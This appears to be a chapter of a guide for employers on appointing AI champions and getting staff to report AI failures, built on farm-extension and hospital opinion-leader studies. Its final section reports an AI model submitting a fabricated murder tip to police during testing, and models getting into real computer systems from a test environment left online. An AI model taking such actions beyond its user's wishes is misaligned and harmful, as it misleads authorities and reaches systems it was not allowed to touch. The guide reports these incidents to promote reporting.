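BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, ran the trial in 168 villages in Malawi, before they joined Beaman in the study of 200 villages. In four dry districts they promoted pit planting. In four wetter ones they promoted Chinese composting, a way of turning maize stalks and other leftovers from the harvest into fertiliser. They drew lots to decide who would teach the new method in each village:

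- In 25 villages the government's extension agent did the teaching.
- In 50 villages the agent trained one lead farmer, a literate person whom the village saw as a leader and who was quick to try new methods. Lead farmers had more land and schooling than their neighbours.
- In 45 villages the agent trained five peer farmers. Groups such as women, elders and church members each put forward someone ordinary, and the village settled on five.
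- In the other 48 villages nobody taught either method.

The researchers also offered a reward in about half of the villages in each teaching group. Agents could earn a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser and peer farmers a package of seed each, at a total cost of about $80 per village in every group. To earn the reward, they had to raise the village's average score on a test about the method by 20 percentage points in the first year, and the share of farmers using the method by 20 points in the second.

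The table gives the share of other farmers using each method after two seasons, in percentage points above the share in villages without teaching. In those villages, 1% of farmers used pits and 25% made compost.

| Who taught | Pits, no reward | Pits, reward | Compost, no reward | Compost, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | +2.2 | +5.5 | −3.5 | +19.0 |
| One lead farmer | +0.2 | +6.3 | −4.9 | +14.4 |
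| Five peer farmers | +1.7 | +10.2 | −7.3 | +26.1 |

Rewarded peer farmers came first for both methods. Their lead in pit planting is unlikely to be due to chance, but their lead over rewarded agents in composting could be. The negative figures are all small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by a research network that specialises in such trials, draws on an earlier draft and gives rewarded peer farmers larger gains, of 14 and 39 points. It also puts rewarded lead farmers ahead of agents for composting, while the 2014 paper puts them behind. The trial therefore shows who came first much more reliably than who came second.

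Farmers reported the pit-planting figures themselves. In 34 villages the researchers also sent people to check the fields, and rewarded peer farmers again did best. In this smaller group, though, unrewarded peer farmers also seemed to have some success, and the difference between rewarded and unrewarded peer farmers could have been due to chance.

### Effort and similarity

Without a reward, peer farmers hardly learned the method. They scored about 27% on the test, against 22% for the untrained people in other villages who would have been peer farmers there. With a reward they scored about 40%, twice as much as their untrained counterparts. Rewards also raised the share of villagers who said their teachers had held a training session or demonstration, from 35% to 75% for peer farmers, from 36% to 63% for lead farmers, and from 45% to 64% for agents.

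Effort alone can't explain the results, because rewarded lead farmers also worked much harder but won over fewer people. Trust and connections can't explain them either, because villagers rated lead farmers slightly more trustworthy and better at farming than peer farmers, and were more likely to talk to them every day. Peer farmers had the advantage of circumstances more like those of other villagers. About 43% of villagers said the average peer farmer's land was no bigger than their own, compared with 34% for lead farmers. Among the rewarded peer farmers, those with farms most like their neighbours' were the most persuasive, while having a large family in the village made no clear difference. The researchers didn't assign farm sizes at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay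 and Mobarak, 2019), the published version, adds that farmers were also persuaded by people from their own group.

BenYishay and Mobarak use a simple model to explain how effort and similarity work together when one farmer teaches another a new method. The error in the teacher's message equals the distance between the two farmers' circumstances divided by the teacher's effort. If the distance is 4 and the effort is 1, the error is 4. Doubling the effort halves the error, and a teacher at a distance of 2 gets the same result with no extra work. A teacher who makes no effort sends no usable message, however similar the two farmers are. A farmer with typical circumstances is close to many others at once, so a small reward for that farmer has more effect.

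There were five peer farmers and one lead farmer, so peer farmers may have done better because each had fewer households to reach. But after adjusting for the number of teachers per household, the researchers still found rewarded peer farmers about 18 points ahead of rewarded lead farmers. Without rewards, the two groups did not differ. Being rewarded for persuading their neighbours didn't seem to make peer farmers less trusted, since villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded ones.

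The agents' results are a reason to be cautious about relying on experts. In villages with unrewarded agents, other farmers scored about 29% on the test after the first season, compared with 9% where nobody taught. This was the trial's biggest gain in knowledge, which surprised the researchers, but neither farming method had spread much there a year later. A security team that emails clear guidance to all staff may likewise improve their knowledge without much change in what they do.

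Peer farmers persuaded about a quarter of their neighbours to make compost. Pit planting raised maize harvests, but the researchers couldn't detect any gain from compost. Compost may bring benefits later, but the same methods of persuasion evidently work for practices of very different value. An employer should therefore be sure that a practice is worth spreading before paying people to spread it.

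### Training the messengers isn't enough

In Mozambique, extension agents teach contact farmers, who are meant to teach their neighbours. Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017), in *Seeing is believing?*, compared villages where contact farmers learned from agents in the usual way with villages where they also attended a three-day central course on a new technique. The course led many more contact farmers to use the technique, but it had little effect on anyone else.

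This fits the unrewarded half of the Malawi trial, although a contact farmer in Mozambique who tried to persuade people could have failed for other reasons, such as a technique that suited few farms. Similarly, an employer that sends its champions on a three-day course could improve their work without changing how their teams work. It would need to check the teams' work, because the champions' improvement alone could make the course look successful.

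Similarity may have helped in Mozambique too. A preliminary account of demonstration plots there, also called *Seeing is Believing?*, reports that women adopted 10% more techniques in villages with a female contact farmer. Both men and women in those villages named the female contact farmers, not the male ones, as people they had learned from.

### Trusted colleagues in medicine

Farmers chose the peer farmers for being ordinary, but hospitals have usually asked staff to name the colleagues they most respect. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, reviewed 24 randomised trials of this approach for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. In the 18 trials with comparable measures of how often staff followed a recommended practice, the median gain was 10.8 percentage points. With that gain, if 50 in 100 patients would otherwise have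 received the recommended care, about 61 would receive it. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points. An earlier edition of the review put the median at 12.

Many of the trials combined opinion leaders with lectures, reminders or feedback, which may account for some of the gain. In five trials, both groups got the same extra help, but only one group also got opinion leaders. The median gain in those trials was 7.1 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 19. Those five trials are probably the better guide to what trusted colleagues would add at an employer that already has training and a policy.

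Whether patients benefited is uncertain. Only three trials counted events such as heavy bleeding or the return of a cancer, and only one of them, on bleeding after childbirth, found a clear improvement. None of the 24 trials reported the programme's cost. Most gave little detail about what the opinion leaders did, and 16 did not describe how often these leaders met their colleagues.

The 10.8-point figure can't be used to predict what champions will achieve. Flodgren and colleagues treat champions as a different kind of programme, because nobody knows whether their influence comes from trust or from management's backing.

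#### A success and two failures

Until the 1990s, many doctors routinely performed a caesarean section if the mother had had one before, even though guidelines encouraged them to offer an attempt at a normal birth. *Retailing Research*, an article on childbirth care, argues that circulating such guidelines informed doctors and improved their attitude to research, but that few if any evaluations had found a significant change in what they did.

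A Canadian trial that Lomas published in 1991 compared two ways of going further, at 16 hospitals with 76 doctors. In one group, reviewers checked doctors' records against the guideline and reported the results back to them. In another, an opinion leader, a colleague whom the doctors had named as influential, taught them about it. After two years, the records of all 3,552 women concerned showed that checking and reporting back had made no difference. In the opinion leaders' group, the rate of attempted normal births was 46% higher than in a group that got neither, and the rate of normal births was 85% higher. The overall caesarean rate fell only in the opinion leaders' group, and the researchers found no harm to the women or babies.

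Lomas assigned whole groups of doctors but analysed the women one by one. Women with the same doctor tend to get similar care, so this analysis makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the lead over checking and reporting back was about 15 percentage points, which is large for this kind of programme.

A 1996 trial by Hodnett, also in childbirth, used opinion leaders among nurses to try to reduce the use of epidurals, injections that numb the lower body during labour, but epidurals didn't become less common. The groups differed at the start, so the comparison was unreliable. But Flodgren and colleagues suggest another likely reason, that some women regard an epidural as better care. The patient makes the choice, however well an opinion leader persuades the nurses. Office staff can be in the same position if a client insists on an answer within the hour, or a manager sets a deadline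 that leaves no time to check what the AI tool wrote. The employer should then change the deadline before looking for a more persuasive colleague.

Another trial, which Rycroft-Malone published in 2012, tested a programme to shorten the time that patients go without fluids before surgery. It was the only trial in the review where opinion leaders taught people outside their own profession, and they did so through a website instead of in person. Fasting times were about the same as in hospitals without the programme. One trial can't establish why, but the opinion leaders were not much like the people they taught and put in little personal effort.

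#### Easier for some practices than others

In a study of heart attack care, Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) found that opinion leaders combined with performance feedback sped up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers, which are simple and fairly safe. The combination didn't increase the use of clot-dissolving drugs in elderly patients. In those patients the drugs are effective but riskier, and doctors often had reasons to hold back. If offices are similar, trusted colleagues may spread a simple habit, such as signing in to the approved tool, more easily than one that takes judgement, such as deciding when an AI-written report needs a full check.

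Use of an outdated drug, lidocaine, fell by about half during the study in hospitals with and without opinion leaders. Without a comparison group, people would probably have credited the opinion leaders with the drop.

Opinion leaders can also change attitudes for a year or more. *Reducing HIV-related stigma and discrimination in healthcare settings* describes a study in which popular staff at 20 hospitals attended four weekly 90-minute training sessions, followed by regular reunions. A year later, staff at those hospitals were less inclined to avoid patients with HIV than staff at 20 other hospitals. The difference was modest, about two points on a scale built from eight five-point questions, and the scale measured what staff said they would do.

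### Finding out whom colleagues trust

Researchers can find opinion leaders in several ways. They can ask everyone in a group to name people, ask a few well-informed insiders, ask people to rate their own influence, observe who turns to whom, or pick people in senior positions. Self-ratings are the least convincing, because colleagues may not agree with them. Observation takes the most time, but *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention* describes a well-known HIV-prevention method that uses it. Organisers observe a community to find its most trusted members, and over the life of the programme they train 15% of the population to bring up safer behaviour in everyday conversation.

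In the trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed, asking everyone led to a median gain of 10 points and asking a few insiders to a gain of 11. The two methods were tested in different trials, so the similar gains don't prove they are equally good. They also often identify different people. But an employer with a small team can reasonably ask three people who know it well, such as the team's administrator, instead of running a survey.

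Surveys asking staff to name influential colleagues can get few answers. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* tested two questionnaires on 695 staff at an English mental health trust. One asked people to name those with whom they had discussed schizophrenia in the past year, who usually gave the advice, and how often and by what means they communicated. The other asked only who strongly influenced local practice. Only 15% and 13% of staff answered the questions about colleagues. Thirteen people were named by more than one colleague, and only 21 of the 695 staff named any of those thirteen.

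Coverage is the share of the whole group that names at least one of the chosen people. It was 3% in the English study and 58% in another. The English questions were part of a longer survey, the trust's staff list was out of date, and some people may have been reluctant to name colleagues. An employer should therefore ask about colleagues on a separate, short form. This also protects the baseline survey, since people who have just been promised anonymity may be suspicious of a question that asks for names.

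No one seems to have tested a form for AI, but these questions follow the same approach:

- Whose advice about using AI at work have you taken in the past month?
- If you weren't sure whether a client's document could go into an AI tool, whom would you ask first?
- Whose work would you trust to be accurate, even if AI had helped with it?
- Whose job is most like yours?

Staff can also note on the form whether each person they name is on their team and how often the two of them talk. People whom colleagues name only for AI tips are probably the enthusiasts. Someone whom colleagues name for questions about a client's document, and who has a job like theirs, is a better candidate for spreading caution.

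The two people with the most votes don't always make the best pair. Suppose that in a department of 30, 14 people name Ruth, 12 name Tom and 8 name Dan. Ten people name both Ruth and Tom, but nobody names both Ruth and Dan. Ruth and Tom together are named by 16 people, while Ruth and Dan are named by 22, so Ruth and Dan are the better pair for announcing which tool the employer has approved. Ruth and Tom may be better for teaching people to check AI output, because ten colleagues would see two people they trust doing it.

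The employer should talk to the people it picks before announcing anything. If they think the rule is pointless, it is better to hear why than to have them promote it half-heartedly. Formal duties can weaken an opinion leader's influence, according to research that Flodgren and colleagues cite, so a title and a slot at the monthly meeting may do less good than a few conversations at people's desks. People's standing among their colleagues changes, so the employer can't rely on the same list for years.

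### Are keen AI users the right people to urge caution?

Keen users are the easiest to recruit. They can help with a colleague's first attempt, and they have usually seen the tool fail in ways a beginner wouldn't expect. A warning from them may also carry more weight than the same warning from the security team, because colleagues are less likely to suspect them of wanting to stop people using AI.

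But enthusiasts resemble Malawi's lead farmers, whom agents picked partly for being quick to try new things. Those lead farmers fell behind peer farmers once both had a reward. In the later trial of 200 villages, extension agents could choose eager, persuasive farmers, yet the practice spread in fewer villages than when Beaman and colleagues picked two well-connected people. A colleague who watches an enthusiast finish a report in ten minutes may conclude that it takes special talent. An enthusiast who has learned where the tool tends to go wrong may check only those places, and a beginner who copies this will miss mistakes elsewhere.

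Some AI enthusiasts have the worst habits. The child protection worker in Victoria was in effect an unofficial AI champion, and an employer asking for volunteers to promote AI could easily have ended up with the same person. Before appointing anyone, an employer should ask them to go through a recent piece of work and show what they left out of the prompt and how they checked the answer. It could also ask when they last decided against using AI. Someone who can't think of an occasion may be good at teaching the software but shouldn't be teaching colleagues when not to use it.

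For most teams the sensible choice is probably a careful colleague with a typical workload, with a keen user to answer technical questions. In a claims department, that might be someone who handles as many files as everyone else and started using the assistant a few months ago. Colleagues can see that this person checks every figure and still finishes work on time. An expert should decide questions that have a right answer, such as whether the law allows a type of document to go into the tool, and the colleague should pass the answer on. This arrangement is inferred from evidence on farms and hospitals, and nobody has tested it with AI.

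#### How AI changes who people turn to

An AI tool can also change who becomes influential. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers chose at random who got an AI assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge and who worked as usual. After three months, the people with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, meaning they worked and shared knowledge with more colleagues, and more often. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge, while generalists gained the most in productivity, measured by the number of projects they worked on.

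Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, it probably caused the change. The result covers one firm over three months, and it doesn't show whether colleagues wanted advice about AI or about the specialists' own subjects, or whether anyone checked the answers they got.

If an employer gives the assistant to one group first, some of that group will probably become more influential because they had it. The employer therefore partly creates its own opinion leaders when it chooses who gets early access, so it should include careful people and not only those who ask most insistently. It should also ask for nominations again about three months after everyone has the tool, because the people whom colleagues consult may have changed since before the launch.

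Specialists could be useful for catching errors because they know enough to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. A tax specialist may see at once that the assistant has put the wrong filing deadline in a letter. A colleague without that knowledge can't learn to spot the mistake by watching, so it is more useful for them to learn to ask the specialist before sending the letter.

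## Defining the champion's job

An employer has to tell its champions what the job is, especially whether it includes keeping a record of colleagues who break the rules. Many hospitals have asked their champions both to help colleagues and to monitor them, and the two duties interfere with each other.

### Coaching colleagues and recording their lapses

In *The role as a champion is to not only monitor*, Goedken, Livorsi and colleagues (2019) report that most of the staff they interviewed at ten US veterans' hospitals described hand-hygiene champions as people who coached colleagues. Most descriptions also included watching colleagues and recording whether they cleaned their hands. The ward's nurse manager usually picked the champion. Some hospitals told everyone who the champion was, and others kept it secret. One interviewee said the hospital used to call champions "secret shoppers".

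When colleagues knew who the champions were, the champions' records overstated how often staff usually cleaned their hands. Staff cleaned their hands more when they saw the champion nearby, and some asked, "don't write me up". Champions didn't want to get their colleagues or their ward into trouble, so they might record only the good behaviour. One hospital's infection specialist compared this to a fox guarding the hen house. Suppose staff clean their hands on 50 of every 100 occasions when nobody is watching, and on 70 when the champion is around. If the champion leaves out half of the 30 missed occasions, the record shows clean hands on 70 of 85 occasions, or 82%.

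Secret champions couldn't coach anyone without giving themselves away. At one hospital, a manager asked a champion to tell colleagues about the work. The champion complained of having been "outed" and doubted that the observations would be useful afterwards.

There is a case for having champions both record lapses and correct them. A champion works on the ward all day, so they see more than a visiting inspector and can speak up right after a lapse. One infection-control nurse told champions that silently recording a colleague's repeated lapses would produce decent data, but "you're not acting on the cause". Another thought that keeping the record reminded champions to clean their own hands. Goedken and colleagues also cite a hospital in the American Midwest that trained a different junior doctor as champion each day. These doctors gave their teams immediate feedback, and compliance rose and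 stayed up.

Immediate feedback is the strongest of these arguments, but it only requires the champion to be present and willing to speak, not to write anything down. At a hospital in Cape Town, an independent team did the counting while champions passed the results on to the wards, and compliance improved there too.

Goedken and colleagues advise hospitals to consider limiting the champion's role to overcoming resistance and supporting good practice, and leaving auditing to someone else. Their evidence shows that staff felt a conflict between supporting colleagues and auditing them, but not that separating these duties leads to cleaner hands. They relied on what people told them in one health system and didn't watch champions at work.

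The argument for separation is stronger in an office. Hospitals use staff as observers because they have few other ways to check whether nurses clean their hands. An employer can learn a good deal about AI use from network logs, upload filters and the approved tool's stored prompts, so it depends less on a champion's notes. It is more important that colleagues ask the champion awkward questions, and they will stop asking if the answers are recorded.

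### How much champions achieve

*The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviews 35 studies that tried to separate the effect of champions from that of other measures. Of the seven that looked at whether a whole organisation took up something new, such as a programme or a computer system, five found more uptake where there was a champion. Results were mixed in the 17 studies that looked at what individual staff did, and they were also mixed for patients.

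Five out of seven positive studies is weaker evidence than it sounds. The review called champions effective if at least 60% of studies found a statistically significant benefit. With one fewer positive study, the share would have been 57% and the verdict "mixed". Counting studies also doesn't show how large the benefit was.

Most of the studies can't establish cause and effect. Twenty-three collected data at a single point in time, and 25 measured champions only by asking whether there was one, or how strongly people agreed that there was. An organisation that appoints a champion is probably already keener on the new practice, which can make champions look more effective than they are. They can also look less effective. In one study of cystic fibrosis clinics, staff who reported a champion were less likely to follow a guideline on helping parents stop smoking, perhaps because clinics that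 were doing badly had appointed one.

The review includes one cluster-randomised trial, but even that trial doesn't seem to have assigned champions at random. It tested feedback drawn from electronic records, and the researchers learned through interviews which clinics had a champion.

Two other studies come closer to testing whether champions work. In one, researchers placed champions at random in 23 hospital units and compared those units with 23 similar ones that had none. Flu vaccination among staff in the champions' units rose from 44% to 54% in a year and ended about 11% higher than in the other units. The gain was worthwhile, but almost half the staff were still unvaccinated, whereas employers that required the vaccine got nearly all their staff vaccinated.

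The other is *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion*, which covers a children's intensive care unit whose champion, a doctor, went on maternity leave. The unit used urinary catheters, which can cause infections, 17% less when she was there. Its use of another kind of catheter hardly changed, so the patients probably weren't less ill at those times. This is good evidence that one person made a difference on one unit. According to Santos and colleagues, this champion also audited catheter use, so auditing and persuading can sometimes go together, though counting catheters is less personal than noting which colleague forgot to wash their hands.

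Santos and colleagues found no reports of harm from champions, but they note that the time involved could be used in other ways. They advise organisations to plan an evaluation before appointing any.

### One champion or several

Damschroder, Banaszak-Holl and colleagues (2009), in *The role of the champion in infection prevention*, interviewed 86 people at US hospitals between 2005 and 2007. They found that one well-placed champion could bring in a new technology, but that changing people's behaviour took more than one, because several professions had to cooperate. Champions struggled most where wards or professions worked badly together. Merely appointing people didn't work, and successful champions tended to care about the practice already.

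If this holds in offices, one energetic person in the IT department might get the approved assistant installed for everyone, but getting staff to check its output would take several people. That fits the argument for having champions teach checking in pairs, though the interviews don't show how many champions are enough.

Other hospitals have used link nurses, who work on an ordinary ward and connect it with the hospital's infection-control team. Dekker, Jongerden and colleagues (2019), in *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals*, found 29 publications about them but only one randomised trial, from a Hong Kong hospital in 1990. Link nurses in that trial taught their colleagues how to care for urinary catheters. Five weeks later, incorrect practice had fallen from 63% to 36% on their wards and from 68% to 48% on the wards without link nurses, so the nurses may account for only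 about seven points of the 27-point drop. The comparison group was only three wards, and nobody checked whether the gain lasted.

The review is more useful on why these programmes fail. Link nurses often had no time for the work, and doctors sometimes didn't accept their role. In an Egyptian survey of 205 head nurses who were supposed to act as link nurses, 48% had never done so. Some publications warned that other staff might stop thinking about infection control because they saw it as the link nurse's job.

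### Citi's network

The American bank Citi runs one of the largest networks of AI champions. Citi (2025) describes its "AI Accelerators" in Hungary as volunteer ambassadors who help colleagues take up the bank's tools. From July 2025 they supported staff in 18 countries. In 2025 Citi had more than 2,000 people in its champion and accelerator programmes, whose job also included telling the technology department how to improve the tools. The number later reached about 4,000, according to AI News, which cites a Business Insider report. That is about one for every 45 of Citi's roughly 182,000 employees.

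The same report says that more than 70% of Citi's staff use its approved AI tools in some form. That figure is no evidence that the champions caused the uptake, because Citi was doing several other things at once. It built its assistant into Microsoft Teams, which staff already used, and in autumn 2025 it began training 175,000 employees to write better prompts (Paoli, 2025, *Citi begins retraining 175,000 employees in working with AI*). Some staff would have tried the tools anyway. "In some form" could also include people who opened the assistant once, and the figure doesn't cover unapproved tools or what staff typed in.

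Tim Ryan, Citi's head of technology, told a conference that getting staff to support the strategy and equipping them to carry it out was "the single biggest reason we have momentum", Banking Dive reports. He may be right, but he is judging his own programme. According to an account of the bank's 2026 AI summit, Citi encouraged early use and refined its controls along the way because waiting for perfect metrics could have slowed progress. That approach is reasonable for a tool that handles public information but riskier with customers' data, and it makes it harder to find out later what the champions contributed.

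The champions' link to the people who build the tools is the part most worth copying, because a champion who can get a fault fixed can offer colleagues more than advice. Citi says staff feedback helped it decide which features to add first, such as live chat in Citi Stylus, its tool for analysing documents.

### Tasks, hours and training

The champion should mainly show colleagues how to use AI safely for work they already do, demonstrating on one of the team's own documents. Developers interviewed for *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* found demonstrations on their own team's tasks more useful than general advice. Champions who talked openly about what had gone wrong helped some of these developers form realistic expectations. One developer received more than ten invitations to AI learning sessions in some weeks and did not want to attend any, so one short demonstration a month is probably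 better than a full programme.

Champions can also turn a long policy into something their team can use. For *Role perception of infection control link nurses*, Dekker, van Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 Dutch link nurses. One had condensed several long cleaning protocols into a single plan for the department, and another had put up a large mirror so that colleagues could check their protective clothing. Similarly, a champion on a claims team might make a one-page list of the team's ten most common documents, showing whether each may go into the approved assistant. The security team should confirm the list so that the champion doesn't have to guess at the law.

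The champion shouldn't check colleagues' finished work, because colleagues may then stop checking it themselves, just as some hospital staff might leave infection control to the link nurse.

There is little evidence on how many hours the job needs. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* suggests one or two experts per team with 10% of their time, but nobody has tested that figure. One Dutch hospital released eight link nurses for eight hours a week each and compensated their departments. These arrangements soon become expensive. A company with 1,000 staff in teams of ten would need 200 champions for two per team, and 10% of their time equals 20 full-time jobs. An employer could start with 20 champions in ten teams, which would take the equivalent of two full-time jobs, and see whether those teams change.

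Champions who volunteer seem to do better than those who are nominated, but they may also have more time. In *Implementing antibiotic stewardship in high-prescribing English general practices*, five of nine practices had champions who volunteered. They were enthusiastic, often senior, and had hours set aside for the role. The four nominated champions seemed less engaged and had less time. Of the 55 colleagues who answered a survey, 42 knew who their champion was. An employer can combine nominating and volunteering by asking people whom colleagues trust and letting them say no.

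Training should cover how to talk to colleagues as well as how the tool works. Mozambique's contact farmers learned a technique on a three-day course and used it themselves, but their neighbours mostly didn't. One Dutch link nurse promoted hand hygiene rules, saw no change after two weeks, and didn't know what to do next. Link-nurse programmes typically begin with a course of one to ten days and then hold meetings every one to three months. Two of them brought in experts to teach leadership and change management.

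For AI, half a day of training might be enough to start with. Champions could spend half of it going through their own team's documents with the security team, and the rest rehearsing two conversations, one with a friend who has pasted a client's letter into a personal chatbot and one with a senior manager who has done the same. The conversation with the manager is harder. At the veterans' hospitals, some nurses grew tired of correcting each new group of surgeons, and others called the infection-control specialist instead of challenging a doctor. Champions therefore need a named senior person who will take up such cases with higher-ranking staff.

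### Rewards and a quick answer

In Malawi, peer farmers did much better at spreading new methods when they could earn a reward for their neighbours' results. An employer could copy this, but it has to choose carefully which result to reward. If the reward depends on how few leaks a team has, the champion gains when a colleague keeps quiet about one. If it depends on how often people use the assistant, the champion has a reason to encourage pointless queries like those the Chinese medical-device company got.

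A safer basis for a reward is the whole team's score on the short document test suggested for compulsory training. Someone other than the champion should set and mark the test. The reward could be a bonus, extra leave, or credit in the annual review. The employer should tell all staff about the reward to avoid misunderstandings. *Development and Piloting of Implementation Strategies*, which covers a programme against bleeding after childbirth in four African countries, reports misunderstandings among hospital staff over champions' financial incentives.

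Champions also need quick access to someone who can answer questions and fix the tool. The Dutch link nurses considered this a precondition, and when the infection-control specialist wasn't available, they began to doubt that their efforts mattered. An employer could give champions a direct line to one named person in the security team and one in IT, who would reply within two working days, even if only to say they don't know yet. Most link nurses also wanted someone on their own ward to discuss plans with, which is another reason to appoint champions in pairs.

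### Managers as gatekeepers

A champion's manager controls their workload and can effectively end the role by giving them too much other work. Link nurses also needed the ward manager to make clear to everyone that the role was legitimate, and felt undermined when the manager didn't.

Managers' support for AI can weaken quickly. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025. Each manager watched a randomly assigned two-minute video that summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, summarised evidence that it displaces workers, or gave neutral facts about AI companies.

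Managers who saw the video about lost jobs were less inclined to expand their team's use of AI or argue for it than those who saw the neutral video. The drop was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three managers who saw the job-loss video scored below the neutral group's average. They also planned to hire less, so they weren't thinking of replacing people with AI. Changes in how they saw AI's benefits and risks accounted for roughly 70 to 80% of the drop in support.

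The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI somewhat more willing to argue for it.

People stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted or whether any manager acted on it. The study also measured support for using more AI, not for using it safely. A manager who has become warier of AI might insist on more careful checking, which would help the champion. But a manager who has lost interest might stop giving the champion time for the role, and staff who expect to lose their jobs to AI may think the champion is helping to make that happen. An employer shouldn't launch its champions in the same month it announces job cuts linked to AI. It should also put the champion's hours in writing and remove an equal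 amount of other work, so that the time doesn't depend on how the manager feels about AI.

### What a colleague confides

Sooner or later, someone will admit to a champion that they have broken a rule. If the champion passes on every name, people will stop telling them things. But promising complete secrecy could be worse. Members of the child protection team in Victoria knew for months that a colleague was entering clients' names into ChatGPT, and a champion who had promised secrecy could not have reported it.

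The employer can divide what champions hear into three kinds, and tell staff about the division before anyone confides anything:

- Questions and minor mistakes stay with the champion. An example is a colleague who used a personal chatbot to tidy up a public notice.
- Common problems go to the security team without names. If several people find the approved tool too slow for long contracts, the people who run it need to know.
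- Leaks of restricted data, and errors that have already reached a client, need a report the same day. The champion helps the colleague to make the report, and makes it only if the colleague won't.

Leaving out the name doesn't always hide the person. If a champion on a team of eight says that someone has been pasting medical reports, the manager may guess who handles medical reports. Champions should therefore pool such problems with those from other teams before passing them on. The employer must never ask champions who said what, except in a case that already requires a report, and must be honest that a court or regulator might ask. Protecting people who report their own failures is a separate problem that a champion can't solve alone.

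Some Dutch link nurses spoke privately to a colleague who kept breaking the rules and went to the ward manager if that failed, which is understandable when a patient could catch an infection. With AI, the third rule already requires a report for repeated leaks. For lesser habits, the champion can raise them at a team meeting without naming anyone.

### A one-page role description

This example is for a claims department where two champions share a team. It draws on the hospital evidence, but nobody has tested it with AI.

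| AI champion, claims team | |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help colleagues use the approved assistant safely on their own work |
| What you do | Give one ten-minute demonstration a month on a real type of claim, including what you left out of the prompt and any mistake you caught. Answer questions, or find out the answer. Keep the team's one-page list of permitted documents up to date with the security team. Pass on faults and workarounds without names |
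| What you don't do | Record who breaks the rules, read colleagues' prompts, count how often people use the assistant, or check their finished work |
| Time | Up to four hours a week for six months. Your manager will reduce your caseload by 10% |
| Training | Half a day before you start, then an hour every two months with the other champions |
| Reward | Two days' extra leave if the team's score on the document test rises by 20 percentage points in six months. Everyone on the team knows about this |
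| People who help you | Your fellow champion; one named contact each in security and IT, who reply within two working days; and a named director, who speaks to senior staff when you can't |
| Your manager's part | Tell the team what the job is, protect your hours, follow the same rules, and never ask you to name a colleague |
| What colleagues tell you | Questions and minor mistakes stay with you. Leaks of restricted data and errors that have reached a client need a report the same day. Say this before a colleague tells you the details |
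| Leaving the role | You can stop at any time with two weeks' notice, and it won't count against you |

A busy department is most likely to cut the hours set aside for the champion's work. If it can't spare those hours for every team, it should appoint champions in fewer teams and keep their hours, since link nurses without time for the role often didn't do it at all.

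## Getting staff to report AI failures

A champion can only help with failures that staff report, and reporting one takes more courage than the other safe practices. Checking a draft or switching to the approved tool adds a few minutes of work. Someone who reports a failure has to tell the employer about a mistake, and often also admit to using AI, possibly a banned tool. The benefit goes mainly to colleagues, who can avoid repeating the mistake.

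### What counts as a failure

Staff need to know which events the employer wants to hear about. Most fall into four kinds:

- Someone acted on wrong output. For example, the assistant gives the wrong filing deadline and the letter goes to the client.
- Restricted data went into a tool that the employer hasn't cleared for it, whether a personal chatbot or the company's own assistant.
- An AI agent did something its user didn't want, such as sending an email it was only supposed to draft.
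- Someone caught one of these just in time, which makes it a near miss.

Staff can't report every near miss, because an assistant makes small mistakes all day and nobody would read a report on each one. The near misses worth reporting are those that got past the person who should have caught them and those that keep recurring. The Victorian court report is an example of the first kind, because the team manager had signed it off before a lawyer noticed anything wrong.

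### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had the model inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description in the area. The police system treated the message as spam, so no homicide detective received it.

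Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. Anyone who noticed the tip could have argued that the model had broken no instruction and that there was nothing to report. It is therefore safer to ask staff to report anything an agent did that its user wouldn't have wanted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
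|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and nearly all of that delay came before anyone detected it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither side knew the tip existed until Anthropic found it in its own test logs, so even an immediate report on 28 September would have saved only nine days.

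Anthropic had already looked for similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found those cases by reviewing records of cybersecurity tests, whereas the false tip came from a different kind of test. An employer that learns of one failure should immediately ask where else it could have happened.

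The logs held the evidence in this case, so nobody had to admit anything. In an office, the failure may have happened in a personal account on someone's phone, which the employer doesn't log. The employer will probably learn of it only if the person responsible, or a colleague who saw it, reports it.

### Why a well-led ward can have more errors on record

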